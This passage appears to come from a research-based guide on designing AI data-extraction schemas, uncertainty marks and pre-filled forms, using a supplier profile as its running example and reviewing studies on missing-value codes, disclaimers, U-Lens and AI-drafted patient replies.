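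Two features of the list would be risky to copy. First, SDMX allows the reader to assume that a figure without a code is A, a normal value. That makes sense for an agency that checks its figures before publication, but if an assistant forgot to add a code, its guess would count as normal. Second, according to its introduction, the list mixes different kinds of information. Some codes describe the quality of a figure and others explain why there isn't one, so a system with room for only one code may have to choose between two that apply.

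Health records have a more detailed set of reasons for gaps. FHIR is a widely used standard for exchanging health records, maintained by the organisation HL7. HL7's *DataAbsentReason* (2019) defines 15 codes for why an expected value is missing. Several of them would also suit a supplier profile:

| Code | Meaning | Example for Hexley |
|---|---|---|
| unknown | A value should exist, but nobody knows it | The letter gives no founding year |
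| not-asked | The process didn't lead to the value | The buyer's first enquiry didn't mention revenue |
| asked-unknown | The source was asked and doesn't know | J. Pell can't say when the company began |
| asked-declined | The source was asked and declined | Hexley won't disclose its revenue |
| temp-unknown | The value may become known | Hexley will send its accounts next month |
| not-applicable | No proper value exists | The expiry date of a certificate Hexley doesn't hold |

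The buyer can ask about revenue if nobody has yet, but there's no point in asking again if Hexley has declined to answer.

Other codes require more information than an assistant usually has. "Not-performed" means nobody carried out the test or observation. An AI that only has a recording of the consultation can't verify that, so it should use "unknown". In FHIR, "unsupported" means the source system couldn't handle the field, but it is easy to misread as meaning that the value lacks evidence.

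The standard also shows how to give a reason for a missing value in a required field. In an example from HL7 Europe, a record of a medical procedure requires a date, but the date is unknown. The record omits the date and attaches the code "unknown" in its place, using an extension that HL7 defines in *Data Absent Reason* (2026). For a field with a closed list of values, HL7 recommends using the list's own "unknown" entry if it has one.

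The FHIR profile *SymptomAbsentObservation* allows a reason for missing data only when there is no value. Without this rule, a record could contain both "unknown" and a figure, and different programs might use different ones. HL7's *US Core Implementation Guide*, which covers American health records, also requires systems that request data to be able to process entries explicitly marked as missing. If the purchasing department's database turned every null into a zero, it would erase the assistant's distinction between an unknown value and a zero.

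### Filler that looks like data

The opposite approach is to fill the gap with a standard value. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SO-Bench*, tested how well models extract data from images into nearly 1,800 different schemas. Their prompt included rules for a required field whose value the model can't find. The model first uses any default in the schema. Otherwise, it writes:

- "#" for text
- the first listed value for a closed list
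- 0 for a number, or the lowest permitted value if the schema sets a minimum
- "false" for a yes-or-no field
- 1 January 1970 for a date
- as many entries as the minimum count demands, filled according to the same rules

The prompt also tells the model never to hallucinate values. A row of "#" characters meets that standard because nobody would mistake it for a name, but the rule for closed lists doesn't. Under the supplier schema, Hexley's payment-risk rating would be "low" only because the developer typed "low" first. The assistant made up the same rating in the original profile. If the developer had listed the ratings from high to low, Hexley's rating would be "high".

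Filler zeros also distort a program's calculations. If two other suppliers have revenues of £3 million and £5 million, their average is £4 million. Entering zero for Hexley lowers the average to about £2.7 million.

The rules have a reasonable motive. A benchmark needs one correct answer per field, and most of the schemas in this one come from real software that Feng and colleagues couldn't redesign. They followed the same rules when preparing the reference answers, so a model can earn credit for the expected filler. *ExtractBench* (2026), by contrast, gives credit for a correct null and penalises an invented value. A purchasing department can change its own schema, so it doesn't need filler.

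Feng and colleagues also found that six commercial models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all got slightly fewer fields right when the companies' structured-output services enforced the schema than when the schema was only in the prompt. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of correct fields fell from 76.2% to 71.8%. These models are now old, but the result shows that output can fit the schema perfectly and still be wrong.

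### A better schema for the supplier profile

An improved schema can give each field four parts: the source, a status, a reason for any gap or doubt, and the value itself. For the payment-risk rating, it looks like this:

```json
"payment_risk": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "source": {"type": ["string", "null"]},
    "status": {"enum": ["supported", "estimate", "missing"]},
    "reason": {"enum": ["not_in_source", "source_unclear",
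                        "sources_conflict", "not_applicable", null]},
    "value":  {"enum": ["low", "medium", "high", null]}
  },
  "required": ["source", "status", "reason", "value"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

All four parts are required, so the assistant can't leave out the status, but the value can be null. The source comes first because a model writes from left to right and should find the evidence before it writes the value, as with citations. Neither Usman nor Barali and Paudel tested whether this order helps.

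The other fields have the same four parts, apart from the list of references, and differ in the values they accept:

| Field | Permitted values |
|---|---|
| Legal name; registered address | Text or null |
| Year founded | A whole number or null |
| Number of employees | Text, so that a range fits, or null |
| 2025 revenue | A number or null |
| Quality certification | "certified", "working_towards", "none" or null |
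| Customer references | A list of any length, with a source for each name |

The list of references has no minimum. The purchasing software can count the names and report that two are missing, which is more reliable than asking the model to fill three slots honestly. For Hexley, part of the output would be:

```json
{
  "employees": {
    "source": null,
    "status": "estimate",
    "reason": "not_in_source",
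    "value": "25-60"
  },
  "revenue_2025_gbp": {
    "source": null,
    "status": "missing",
    "reason": "not_in_source",
    "value": null
  },
  "quality_certification": {
    "source": "Letter of 3 March 2026: 'working towards ISO 9001'",
    "status": "supported",
    "reason": null,
    "value": "working_towards"
  },
  "customer_references": [
    {
      "source": "Letter of 3 March 2026: 'Brackwater Pumps'",
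      "value": "Brackwater Pumps"
    }
  ]
}
```

The schema alone doesn't stop the parts from contradicting each other, so a program should check each entry before it reaches the database:

1. If the status is "missing", the value must be null and there must be a reason. If the value is null, the status must be "missing".
2. If the status is "supported", there must be a source, and the quoted words must appear in it.
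3. If the status is "estimate", there must be a reason, and the status must stay with the value wherever the software copies it.
4. If there is no status, the program rejects the entry instead of treating it as normal.

When an entry fails, the software should return the error message with a note that a missing value is acceptable, such as "If the letter doesn't give this fact, set the status to missing." Barali and Paudel didn't test this kind of retry, but a similar line in the original prompt reduced padding to below its level when no minimum was set. It also made the models miss more real items.

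Escape values can have the same side effect. With an enforced minimum, allowing "N/A" lowered Ministral 3 14B's share of padded lists from 97% to 24%, but raised the share of real items it missed from 10% to 29%. A developer who adds an escape value should therefore also test it on documents that contain the answer, or the profile may have needless gaps.

### A refusal that software can read

Sometimes the assistant should refuse the whole profile, for instance because the buyer's records list two companies called Hexley Castings. If the schema only permits a profile, the assistant has to fill in one that may describe the wrong company or break the format. The developer can permit a second kind of output:

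```json
{
  "result": "refused",
  "reason": "ambiguous_supplier",
  "question": "Which Hexley Castings wrote the letter of 3 March 2026?",
  "profile": null
}
```

The purchasing software can recognise "refused", save nothing and show the question to the buyer.

In Usman's support-ticket test, Opus 4.8 did something similar without being asked. It ignored the required fields and returned valid JSON of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. The receiving program would still have rejected the format, but a developer could read the cause in the log. Constrained decoding would have prevented the model from doing this, so the schema has to include a way to refuse.

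OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* describes a built-in refusal message that programs can detect. OpenAI introduced it for unsafe requests, so a developer shouldn't count on it to flag a missing fact.

### When a model won't use the escape value

A schema can allow "unknown" as a value, but it can't ensure that the model uses it. Even Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model, used the escape value in only 10% of the trials about social media posts. The developer should therefore test the chosen model on documents that lack the facts in question. Usman recommends testing each kind of task separately. The results should also count replies that break the format, which some measures, such as the hallucination rate in *EviBench* (2026), leave out.

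If the model fails the test, the simplest fix is to use another model. If cost or privacy rules that out, the developer can split the task in two. The assistant first answers in prose whether the letter gives the revenue, and the software requests a figure only if the answer is yes. This could work for a model like GPT-5.5, which was honest in prose, but not for the open models that fabricated in prose too. Training a model to put honesty ahead of the format is another option, but few purchasing departments could do it themselves.

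A program that replaces any value without a matching quote with null would remove the revenue figure invented for Hexley. It would be less effective for the payment-risk rating, because the assistant could support "low" with "We take quality seriously", a real quote that has nothing to do with paying bills.

It may be best not to ask the model to fill in a field like this. The developer can take the payment-risk rating out of the assistant's schema and have the software send that question to the finance department. This only works for facts the developer knows in advance will be missing. Hexley's revenue might be in the next supplier's letter, so the revenue field has to stay, even though the model might fill it in when the figure is missing.

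## Where uncertainty marks appear and how readers respond

A status such as "estimate" can stay attached to Hexley's headcount all the way into the database, but the buyer only benefits if the screen shows it to her. A designer can put the warning in at least six places:

| Position | On the Hexley profile | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Standing notice on the page | "AI can make mistakes", whatever the profile contains | Decide which entries to check, with no help |
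| Score for the whole answer | "Confidence: 58%" | Decide how far to trust the profile as a whole |
| Note before or after the text | "The letter gives no revenue or headcount" | Remember the note and find the entries |
| Mark on a claim | "AI estimate" beside the headcount | Check that entry |
| Shading on single words | "4.2" in dark red | Work out what the colour means and what might be wrong |
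| Separate list of things to check | "2025 revenue: no source, ask Hexley" | Work down the list, going back to the text for context |

The 58% is the average of the nine probabilities in the entry-by-entry table for Hexley. It is far too low for the address, which is almost certainly right, and far too high for the revenue, which is almost certainly wrong. A single score works better for a short answer to one question than for a form.

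### Standing notices

A standing notice is the easiest mark to add because a developer writes it once. But it applies equally to every entry, like an "AI-generated" label, so it can't help the buyer choose which entries to check.

Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the notice that ChatGPT used: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In their first experiment, 603 American adults read an article and rated their agreement with statements about trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners benefit everyone. Those who had read a one-sided article by ChatGPT agreed with the theory more than those who had read about a retired radio host. Putting the notice after the one-sided article did not significantly change agreement. Neither did opening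 with a 174-word explanation of why AI text can be biased or false, although the explanation lowered people's trust in AI in general.

A second experiment, with 620 people, added a correction written for the article. The 77-word correction told readers that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it outlined the main criticisms of the theory. It reduced the article's influence by a modest 0.36 standard deviations. This result favours specific warnings over general ones only weakly, because the correction did not do significantly better than a longer version of the general passage. An assistant also can't easily copy the method, because it would have to know what was wrong to write such a correction, and it could then leave the error out.

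Warnings also failed in a study of autocomplete led by researchers at Cornell University. Participants answered survey questions on social issues, and some saw AI suggestions that deliberately favoured one side. The stated views of those who saw the suggestions moved towards the AI's position, even if they didn't use the suggested text, according to Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. The researchers warned some people before the task and some after it, but "nothing helped", said Mor Naaman, one of them. However, the study measured opinions rather than fact-checking. Its topics included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. No document settles those questions the way Hexley's letter settles its address, so the study is weak evidence of whether a warning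 would make the buyer check an entry.

General warnings do sometimes work. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked students to diagnose a fictional disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a picture. An AI system helped with the first 60 pictures but made systematic mistakes, and the students then judged 25 more alone. Students who had read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer of its bad suggestions than those who had read that it was right 80% of the time, and were less likely to repeat its mistakes when working alone. In a second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases also reduced this carry-over. In a third, people with AI help made more errors than people without it, despite the warning.

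One likely reason for the difference is that suspicious students could check the answer at once by looking at the picture, while readers of the economics article would have needed to know some economics. Even so, telling people to be suspicious doesn't work reliably. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025) reports four experiments in which researchers told people at the start to stay sceptical and check each piece of AI advice, and only one found a benefit.

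There is little evidence on where to put a notice. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) showed 52 people short texts on finance, health and AI and asked them to rate how much the disclaimer had influenced them, from 1 to 5. The ratings averaged 3.23 for small print at the end, 3.40 for bold print at the end and 3.26 for a banner at the top, and the differences were not significant. Ratings still averaged 3.12 when there was no disclaimer, so the question can't have measured influence very well.

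In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 invented chatbot exchanges involving medical advice. The link between a disclaimer and wanting a second opinion varied from one exchange to another. The exchanges also differed in tone and accuracy, so the study can't isolate the effect of the disclaimer.

A company may still want a standing notice for legal reasons. If it knows how often its assistant is wrong, it could follow Vicente and Matute and state the error rate rather than the success rate. It shouldn't expect the notice to replace a mark on the revenue figure.

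### Whole-answer scores, marked steps and shaded words

Villavicencio and colleagues made the most direct comparison of marks at different levels of detail. They gave 192 people in the United States eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. All the participants had experience with language models, and none worked in medicine. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o-mini, prepared in advance, and four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants could open the links in the answer or search the web before answering.

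The researchers divided them into four groups of 48, which all saw the same answers:

- One group saw no marks.
- One saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, drawn as a red bar.
- One saw a diagram with the main claim in the centre and the arguments for and against it around the outside, each with its own uncertainty score.
- One saw red shading on individual words, darker where the model had been less sure of the word. They could hover over a word to see its score and hide the shading below a chosen level.

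The table gives the main results. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group without marks.

| Measure | No marks | Whole-answer score | Marked steps | Shaded words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Same answer when the AI was right | 82.7% | 76.6% | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Same answer when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 51.9% | 57.3% |
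| Confidence in own answer, out of 5 | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Useful marks would make people agree with the AI more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Shading the words raised agreement by nearly 6 percentage points in both cases, so it seems to have reassured people without helping them tell good answers from bad. Perhaps readers assumed that unshaded words had been checked. In the Hexley profile, "certified" might well have no shading, because a model can misread the letter and still assign high confidence to its wording. However, the overall effect only just reached significance, and the researchers compared the groups on about ten measures, so it could be due to chance.

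The diagram reduced outside checking. Participants who saw it searched the web on 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% in the group without marks, and opened links on 31.8%, compared with 55.7%. The link figures need caution because the paper also reports that the diagram group opened links on 11.8% of questions when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong, which can't average 31.8%. In line with the search figures, participants who saw the diagram said they had relied on the AI's answer 74.3% of the time, compared with 67.5% without marks, though they didn't agree with the AI more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that they used the diagram to judge the answer instead of checking it elsewhere.

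The whole-answer score slightly lowered people's confidence in their own answers (by 0.23 standard deviations), and the diagram lowered it more (by 0.40). Some loss of confidence was reasonable, because people who saw no marks rated their confidence at 4.25 out of 5 but got a third of the questions wrong. However, the whole-answer score didn't significantly increase checking or reduce mistakes.

No kind of mark reliably improved accuracy. The researchers suggest this was because the model's scores were often too confident and the questions were hard even for people who looked things up. One participant reported checking carefully on the web and feeling very confident, but got only half the answers right. The study was also designed to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a small improvement. Good marks might help the buyer more, since her task is easier: she only has to compare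 an entry with a one-page letter.

The study can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because each level also had its own way of estimating uncertainty and its own way of drawing it:

| Mark | Where the number came from | How it looked |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-answer score | The model's stated uncertainty | Bar |
| Marked steps | The model's stated uncertainty about each argument, then adjusted | Diagram of linked boxes |
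| Shaded words | The probabilities the model gave its words | Coloured background |

Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used a different method for each level. They argue that each level needs its own method in practice, and that forcing one on all three would produce unrealistic displays and handicap some of them. This is a good defence if the aim is to choose between three existing displays, but a weaker one for the claim that finer detail changes behaviour, because the displays also differed in other ways. The diagram, for instance, also set out arguments for and against the answer. One participant who saw it didn't check further because the AI had seemed "to summarize all key information", which may have nothing to do with uncertainty marks. A cleaner test would show one set of scores in the same style for words, claims and whole answers.

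### A ranked list of things to check

*U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses long answers in which many passages may be doubtful and the reader has time to check only a few. The system highlights doubtful passages, which can be a single word, a sentence, a longer section or two statements that seem to conflict. A panel beside the text lists them in order of priority. Clicking one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests what to do, such as searching for a source, asking the model to clarify, or leaving the matter for later.

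The researchers ranked the passages with a small statistical model they trained on 7,059 passages that an AI judge with web search had labelled as supported or not. The statistical model uses signals from the writing model, such as word probabilities, to estimate the chance that a passage is supported. The priority score is one minus that chance. Passages that seem to conflict instead get their score from the program that finds them.

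Eighteen people aged 18 to 26 tried the system in a realistic task. Each had to check an AI-written text about a person, an event or a scientific topic before passing it to a teammate, and could make only five checks. They did this once with U-Lens and once with a simpler version that labelled every sentence as having low, medium or high support. Both versions used the same statistical model for sentences, so this study compares the displays more fairly than the medical study did, though the texts came from Qwen3-8B, a small open model.

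| Measure | Sentence labels | U-Lens | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes | Yes |
| Checks spent on text with no error, out of 5 | 1.75 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Mental demand, out of 7 | 5.56 | 3.94 | Yes |
| Quality of the note to the teammate, out of 5 | 2.75 | 3.59 | Yes |
| Correct verdicts on the checked items | 62.5% | 72.5% | No |

People wasted about a third of their checks on text that was fine when they used the labels, but hardly any when they used U-Lens. Some said the labels marked too many sentences and left them to work out where to start. The labels also didn't show what was in doubt, and one participant asked of a marked sentence, "what exactly are you questioning?"

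The suggested actions seem to have helped people work faster without taking over their decisions. People followed the main suggestion in 43 of 90 checks. Ten of the 18 people said the system had helped them decide what to ask a model or look for on a web page.

Finding the right passages did not always lead to the right verdict. Even with U-Lens, people misjudged more than a quarter of the items they checked, and the improvement over the labels could be due to chance. Six participants worried that the list broke up their reading or narrowed their attention, and one said there was "no way" they would check a sentence that the system hadn't marked. Another, when not in a hurry, spent extra time looking for problems outside the marked passages. Eight found the explanations too long or repetitive.

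U-Lens marked smaller passages than the labels did, and it also ranked them, explained the doubt and suggested an action. Because these differences were tested together, the study can't show which mattered most. Mei and colleagues also didn't report how many errors people missed in unmarked text, and missing such errors is the main risk of a list like this.

### Getting used to marks

People tend to pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, which psychologists call habituation. Research on computer security has found this with repeated or vague warnings, and designers of AI marks usually assume the same will happen to theirs.

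*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that makes each warning specific. It sends every exchange with ChatGPT or Claude to a second AI model, usually from another company, which checks for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. The extension then highlights the problem passage and adds a small coloured label below the reply, which users can click for an explanation. It never blocks anything.

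Forty-five people who used chatbots for at least an hour a day kept the tool installed for two weeks. It recorded problems without showing them in the first week, then showed them in the second. Nearly all participants said afterwards that they were more aware of the risks, and they found the tool useful and not very disruptive. But the researchers saw no clear change in how participants used the chatbots. The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of taking part.

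The extension flagged 43.9% of replies in the second week. Many flags repeated a recent one, but even with repeats merged, there was about one new warning for every three replies. More than 90% of the flags were for low-risk problems, most often a possible invented fact. Many were also debatable. When the researchers tested the checking model's instructions, the model agreed with them on whether a conversation contained a problem 75% of the time, and an independent person agreed with them 71% of the time.

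Most of the remaining replies got a green label that read "No issues detected". The checker's judgments are wrong or at least debatable one time in four, so that label could falsely reassure readers, although the study didn't test this.

One week of visible warnings is too short to show whether people get used to them. Todkar sees signs of habituation in the ratings for texts about AI, where a banner at the top scored 3.11 for influence and no disclaimer scored 3.12. A difference of 0.01 is not evidence of habituation, and the survey didn't measure how often people had seen such banners before. None of these studies tracked whether the same readers noticed fewer errors over several weeks, which a purchasing department would need to know.

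Under the cost rule, flags could lose some of their effect and still be useful. But if a month of pointless warnings cut the buyer's chance of noticing a 300-minute error from 80% to below about 44%, flagging would never be the best choice.

### Are finer marks better?

The medical study does not support the common assumption among designers that a mark should point as precisely as possible to the doubtful part, because only the finest marks made people agree with the AI more often. But people used their checks better with U-Lens, which also marked single words in some cases, than with sentence labels.

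It may matter more whether the mark identifies something a person can check. "1987" is one word, but it is also a complete claim about when Hexley began. If the mark reads "founding year: not in the letter", the buyer knows what is in doubt and where to look. A pink background on "1987" may mean only that the model gave several years similar probabilities, and the same pink on "about" may mean that "roughly" was almost as likely.

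On present evidence, the best design is a small number of marks, each attached to a claim and each giving the reader something to do next. Attaching marks to claims has the strongest support, because general notices had little effect and people using U-Lens wasted few checks. Support for adding an action comes mainly from U-Lens, which combined it with other features. Support for keeping marks few comes from complaints about sentence labels, security research and the effort checking takes. No experiment covered here varied only the number of marks.

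### The supplier profile on screen

For the buyer, the screen could show the eight fields on the left and the open items on the right. The entries carry the same marks as in the prose version, with no overall score and no shading. The list on the right might look like this:

| Open item | Problem | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Payment-risk rating | Not in the letter | Ask finance |
| 2025 revenue | Not in the letter | Ask Hexley |
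| Customer reference 2 | The letter names only one customer | Ask Hexley |
| Customer reference 3 | The letter names only one customer | Ask Hexley |
| Number of employees | AI estimate | Ask Hexley |
| Year founded | Not in the letter | Ask Hexley |

The list orders items by how much harm a mistake would do, so the payment-risk rating comes first and the two background facts come last. U-Lens ranked most passages by how doubtful they were, but for this form that would put the founding year above the payment-risk rating. Clicking an item takes the buyer to its field. Five of the six items have the same next step, so one button can draft a single email to J. Pell with all five questions, and another can send the rating to finance. If the buyer postpones an item, it stays on the list until someone supplies the value.

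The list could make her skim the four entries that come from the letter, as some people did with unmarked text in U-Lens. Showing each entry's quote beside it would give her a chance to notice an unmarked error such as "ISO 9001 certified".

If another supplier sent enough documents to fill every field, the list would be empty. A green "No issues detected" message would then overstate what the software has checked. "All 8 fields have a quoted source" is better because it shows the buyer what was checked without implying that each source supports its entry.

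## Fields filled in advance and drafts ready to send

The assistant can show the buyer its estimate of Hexley's headcount beside an empty field, as "25-60 (AI estimate)", or it can pre-fill the field with "25-60" before she opens the form. The information is the same, but she has to act to use the estimate beside the field, while the pre-filled value stays unless she changes it.

### Why people keep what is already there

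A default is an option that takes effect unless somebody changes it. Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* lists three reasons why defaults work: people read them as a recommendation, keeping them is easier than changing them, and people dislike giving up what already seems theirs. The first two matter most for a form. A headcount that is already filled in looks as if somebody has checked it, because people usually check a figure before entering it.

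*Default as advice?* reports a Dutch experiment meant to separate the effect of the recommendation a default implies from the effect of its ease. In the experiment, 1,076 people made hypothetical choices about how their pension fund should invest and handle interest-rate risk. Preselecting an option raised the share who chose it by 19 to 28 percentage points, from a baseline of 45–50%. With the implied advice removed, the rise was still 11 to 22 points. The difference between the two versions was not significant, so the advice may add little, but ease alone clearly has a large effect.

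A pension choice is partly a matter of taste, though. A tax return is a better comparison for Hexley's revenue because both have right answers.

### Wrong values in a tax form

In *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, Fonseca and Grimshaw (2017) had 554 working people in the UK complete an online tax return for a fictional taxpayer, using a profile that listed the taxpayer's income and expenses. Participants kept what was left after tax, and the chance of an audit was never above 10%, so under-declaring paid off on average.

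The researchers varied one field, self-employment income. When it was empty, 75% of participants entered the right figure. When it already held the right figure, 99% submitted it. Wrong figures reduced the share of people who filed a correct return, whether they were too low (because one of two incomes was missing) or too high (because one was counted twice). The average amounts declared, in the experiment's currency, were:

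| Income field | Average declared | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 58,629 | |
| Correct value | 61,936 | Higher than empty |
| Value too high | 67,711 | Higher than empty |
| Value too low | 49,456 | Lower than empty |
| Too low, with a tick box to unlock the field | 44,547 | Lower than too low alone |
| Too low, with a message always on screen | 52,190 | None from too low alone |
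| Too low, with the message only after a low entry | 55,660 | Higher than too low alone |

Much of the damage from the low value was deliberate. Of the 43 people who under-declared in that group, only 15 left the wrong figure alone and were honest everywhere else. The buyer has no motive to be dishonest, so the group with the high value is more like her. About a third of that group, 28 people, left the value in place even though it cost them money. They finished about as fast as honest participants whose form was correct, which suggests that they never compared the figure with the profile.

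A message warned participants that most people in the same position declared more than 40,000 and that lower figures were more likely to lead to an audit. Participants had to tick a box to get past the message. The box was meant to make them think, but it only made the wrong value harder to change. Fewer people filed correctly, and those who did took 56 seconds longer. When the message was always on screen, it had no clear effect on honesty, and honest participants took more than 90 seconds longer.

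Only the message shown in response to a low entry had a significant effect. It raised the amounts people declared but didn't significantly raise the share who filed correctly. A significant result for one version and a non-significant result for the other don't prove that their effects differ. If they do differ, timing is the obvious explanation, because both versions used the same words.

Pre-filling didn't make the form quicker to complete on average, even when the pre-filled value was right. Fonseca and Grimshaw recommend pre-filling only where the tax authority has very reliable data.

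### Checking figures from an AI

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with supposed AI output. They asked 2,784 people to check whether greenhouse-gas figures were correct, using tables from company reports. The researchers presented each figure as "according to the AI" but had prepared the figures by hand, with errors modelled on those that language models make. Everyone saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the answers for the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

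Some participants only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while others also had to type in the right one. Having to type the correction led people to reject fewer figures, both correct and incorrect, so they accepted more wrong ones. Beck and colleagues call this "a weak tendency" and show its size only in a chart. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the typing (68% against 66%), but the gain disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics. For accuracy to rise while people accepted more wrong figures, rejections of correct figures must have fallen by roughly five percentage points or more.

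That trade would be bad for the buyer. The accuracy score weights wrongful rejections and missed errors equally, but she loses a few minutes if she rejects a correct revenue figure and may lose hours if she accepts a wrong one.

Offering a bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference, though a larger one might have worked. The most accurate 10% received only £0.75 on top of a £1.95 fee. It also didn't matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, which suggests that a few early mistakes won't put people on their guard.

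Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. A week earlier, 1,230 of them had answered a survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This correlation held after the researchers controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task, but it doesn't show that making people more sceptical would make them better checkers.

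The kind of error mattered most. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts. In the Hexley profile, "ISO 9001 certified" is this last kind of error.

### Drafted replies to patients

A ready-to-send draft is a pre-filled field that contains a whole message. American hospitals have been trying out drafted replies because patients now message their doctors so often. According to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, the pandemic drove a 157% increase in these messages, and the volume has stayed high.

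In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors check these drafts. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 drafted replies in a simulation, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Four drafts contained serious errors: one misspelt a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

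In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, and only one doctor caught them all. On average, they missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, close to the 70% that the cost rule assumed for unflagged values. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

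Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least one doctor in five must have edited each faulty draft but left the error in, so an edit is poor evidence that someone has checked the facts. All 20 doctors worked from drafts, so the study can't show how often they would have made the same mistakes unaided. A doctor writing alone might also overlook a blood clot, but would be less likely to misspell a familiar medicine.

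### Why doctors ignore most drafts and still miss errors

Hospital records seem to show that staff often pass over AI-drafted replies to patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) examined ten months of computer logs from 75 healthcare professionals in New York. Staff could start from the AI's draft, start from a blank reply or use their usual screen. They chose the draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

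Staff in New York ignored four drafts in five, but this doesn't show that they carefully checked the ones they used. The New York figure measures how often staff used a draft, while the simulation measured how well doctors checked one. Someone can skip a draft because it is long, or because the message needs no answer, and still read the next one carelessly. The New York system produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that got no reply. Staff preferred short, informative drafts, and better prompts raised use from 12% to 20%, which suggests that much of their reluctance was about convenience rather than accuracy.

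Choosing to open a draft can still reduce the harm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error. If staff use a fifth of the drafts, regardless of quality, and miss two-thirds of the errors in them, about 7 faulty replies go out. If every draft already sat in the reply box and staff sent them all, the number would be about 33. (The error rate is invented, and staff may be better at avoiding bad drafts than this assumes.)

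Drafts saved little time. Replies that began with a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for those written from scratch, and staff also spent time reading drafts they didn't use. They may also have chosen drafts for the easier messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that in other hospital pilots, too, clinicians seldom used the drafts, edited nearly all the ones they did use, and didn't consistently save time, though many felt that their workload had fallen.

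### How much editing a draft needs

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much editing AI drafts would need by comparing them with clinicians' own replies to the same messages. They used a language model to match the content. Content found only in the clinician's reply counted as text to add, and content found only in the draft counted as text to delete.

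The best drafts would have cut editing by an estimated 25% to 26%. The top commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, covered 43% of what the clinician wrote, but only 20% of its own text matched the clinician's, so most of the work would be deleting. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* quotes Tim Burdick, a doctor and co-author, who guesses that a draft helps substantially only if it needs less than 30% editing. At 75%, he says, writing from scratch may be quicker. Even the best drafts in the study would need about that much editing, so by his rule of thumb they would save little or no time.

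The measure is strict, however. Using one clinician's reply as a draft for another cut the estimated editing by only 24%, though a doctor might well send a colleague's sensible reply without rewriting three-quarters of it. The study also didn't time any editing. It estimates how much doctors would have to change to get the reply they would have written themselves, and the simulation by Biro and colleagues shows that they may change much less, even when the draft is dangerous.

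The drafts also tended to give answers where clinicians asked questions. Among drafts from small open models without special prompting, 2% included questions about symptoms, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies, and 89% included a medical assessment, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote about constant nausea. The draft suggested that she might need to change her diet because of the medicine, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. The draft had filled in missing information with a plausible explanation, much as the assistant did with Hexley's revenue.

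*Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025) reports that call-centre workers had to correct or delete most of what an AI pre-filled in their call records. For addresses, a window of suggestions popped up whether they wanted it or not, and they had to click through several steps before adding the details by hand, which took longer than filling in an empty box would have.

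### Four ways to make people look

| Remedy | Closest evidence | Cost in time | How people can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave unsupported fields empty | Wrong values in the tax form did more harm than an empty field | Finding the value | Typing a guess |
| Put suggestions beside the field, to copy across | No direct test | A few seconds per value | Copying without reading |
| Ask for a written reason | A randomised experiment with students | About 22 seconds per decision | Writing "looks fine" |
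| Block sending while placeholders remain | No direct test | None once the form is complete | Typing "N/A" or a zero |

When a value has no source, leaving the field empty is the best-supported option, because the tax experiment directly compared empty fields with wrong ones. But people in that experiment did best when fields were filled in correctly, which is a reason not to leave every field empty.

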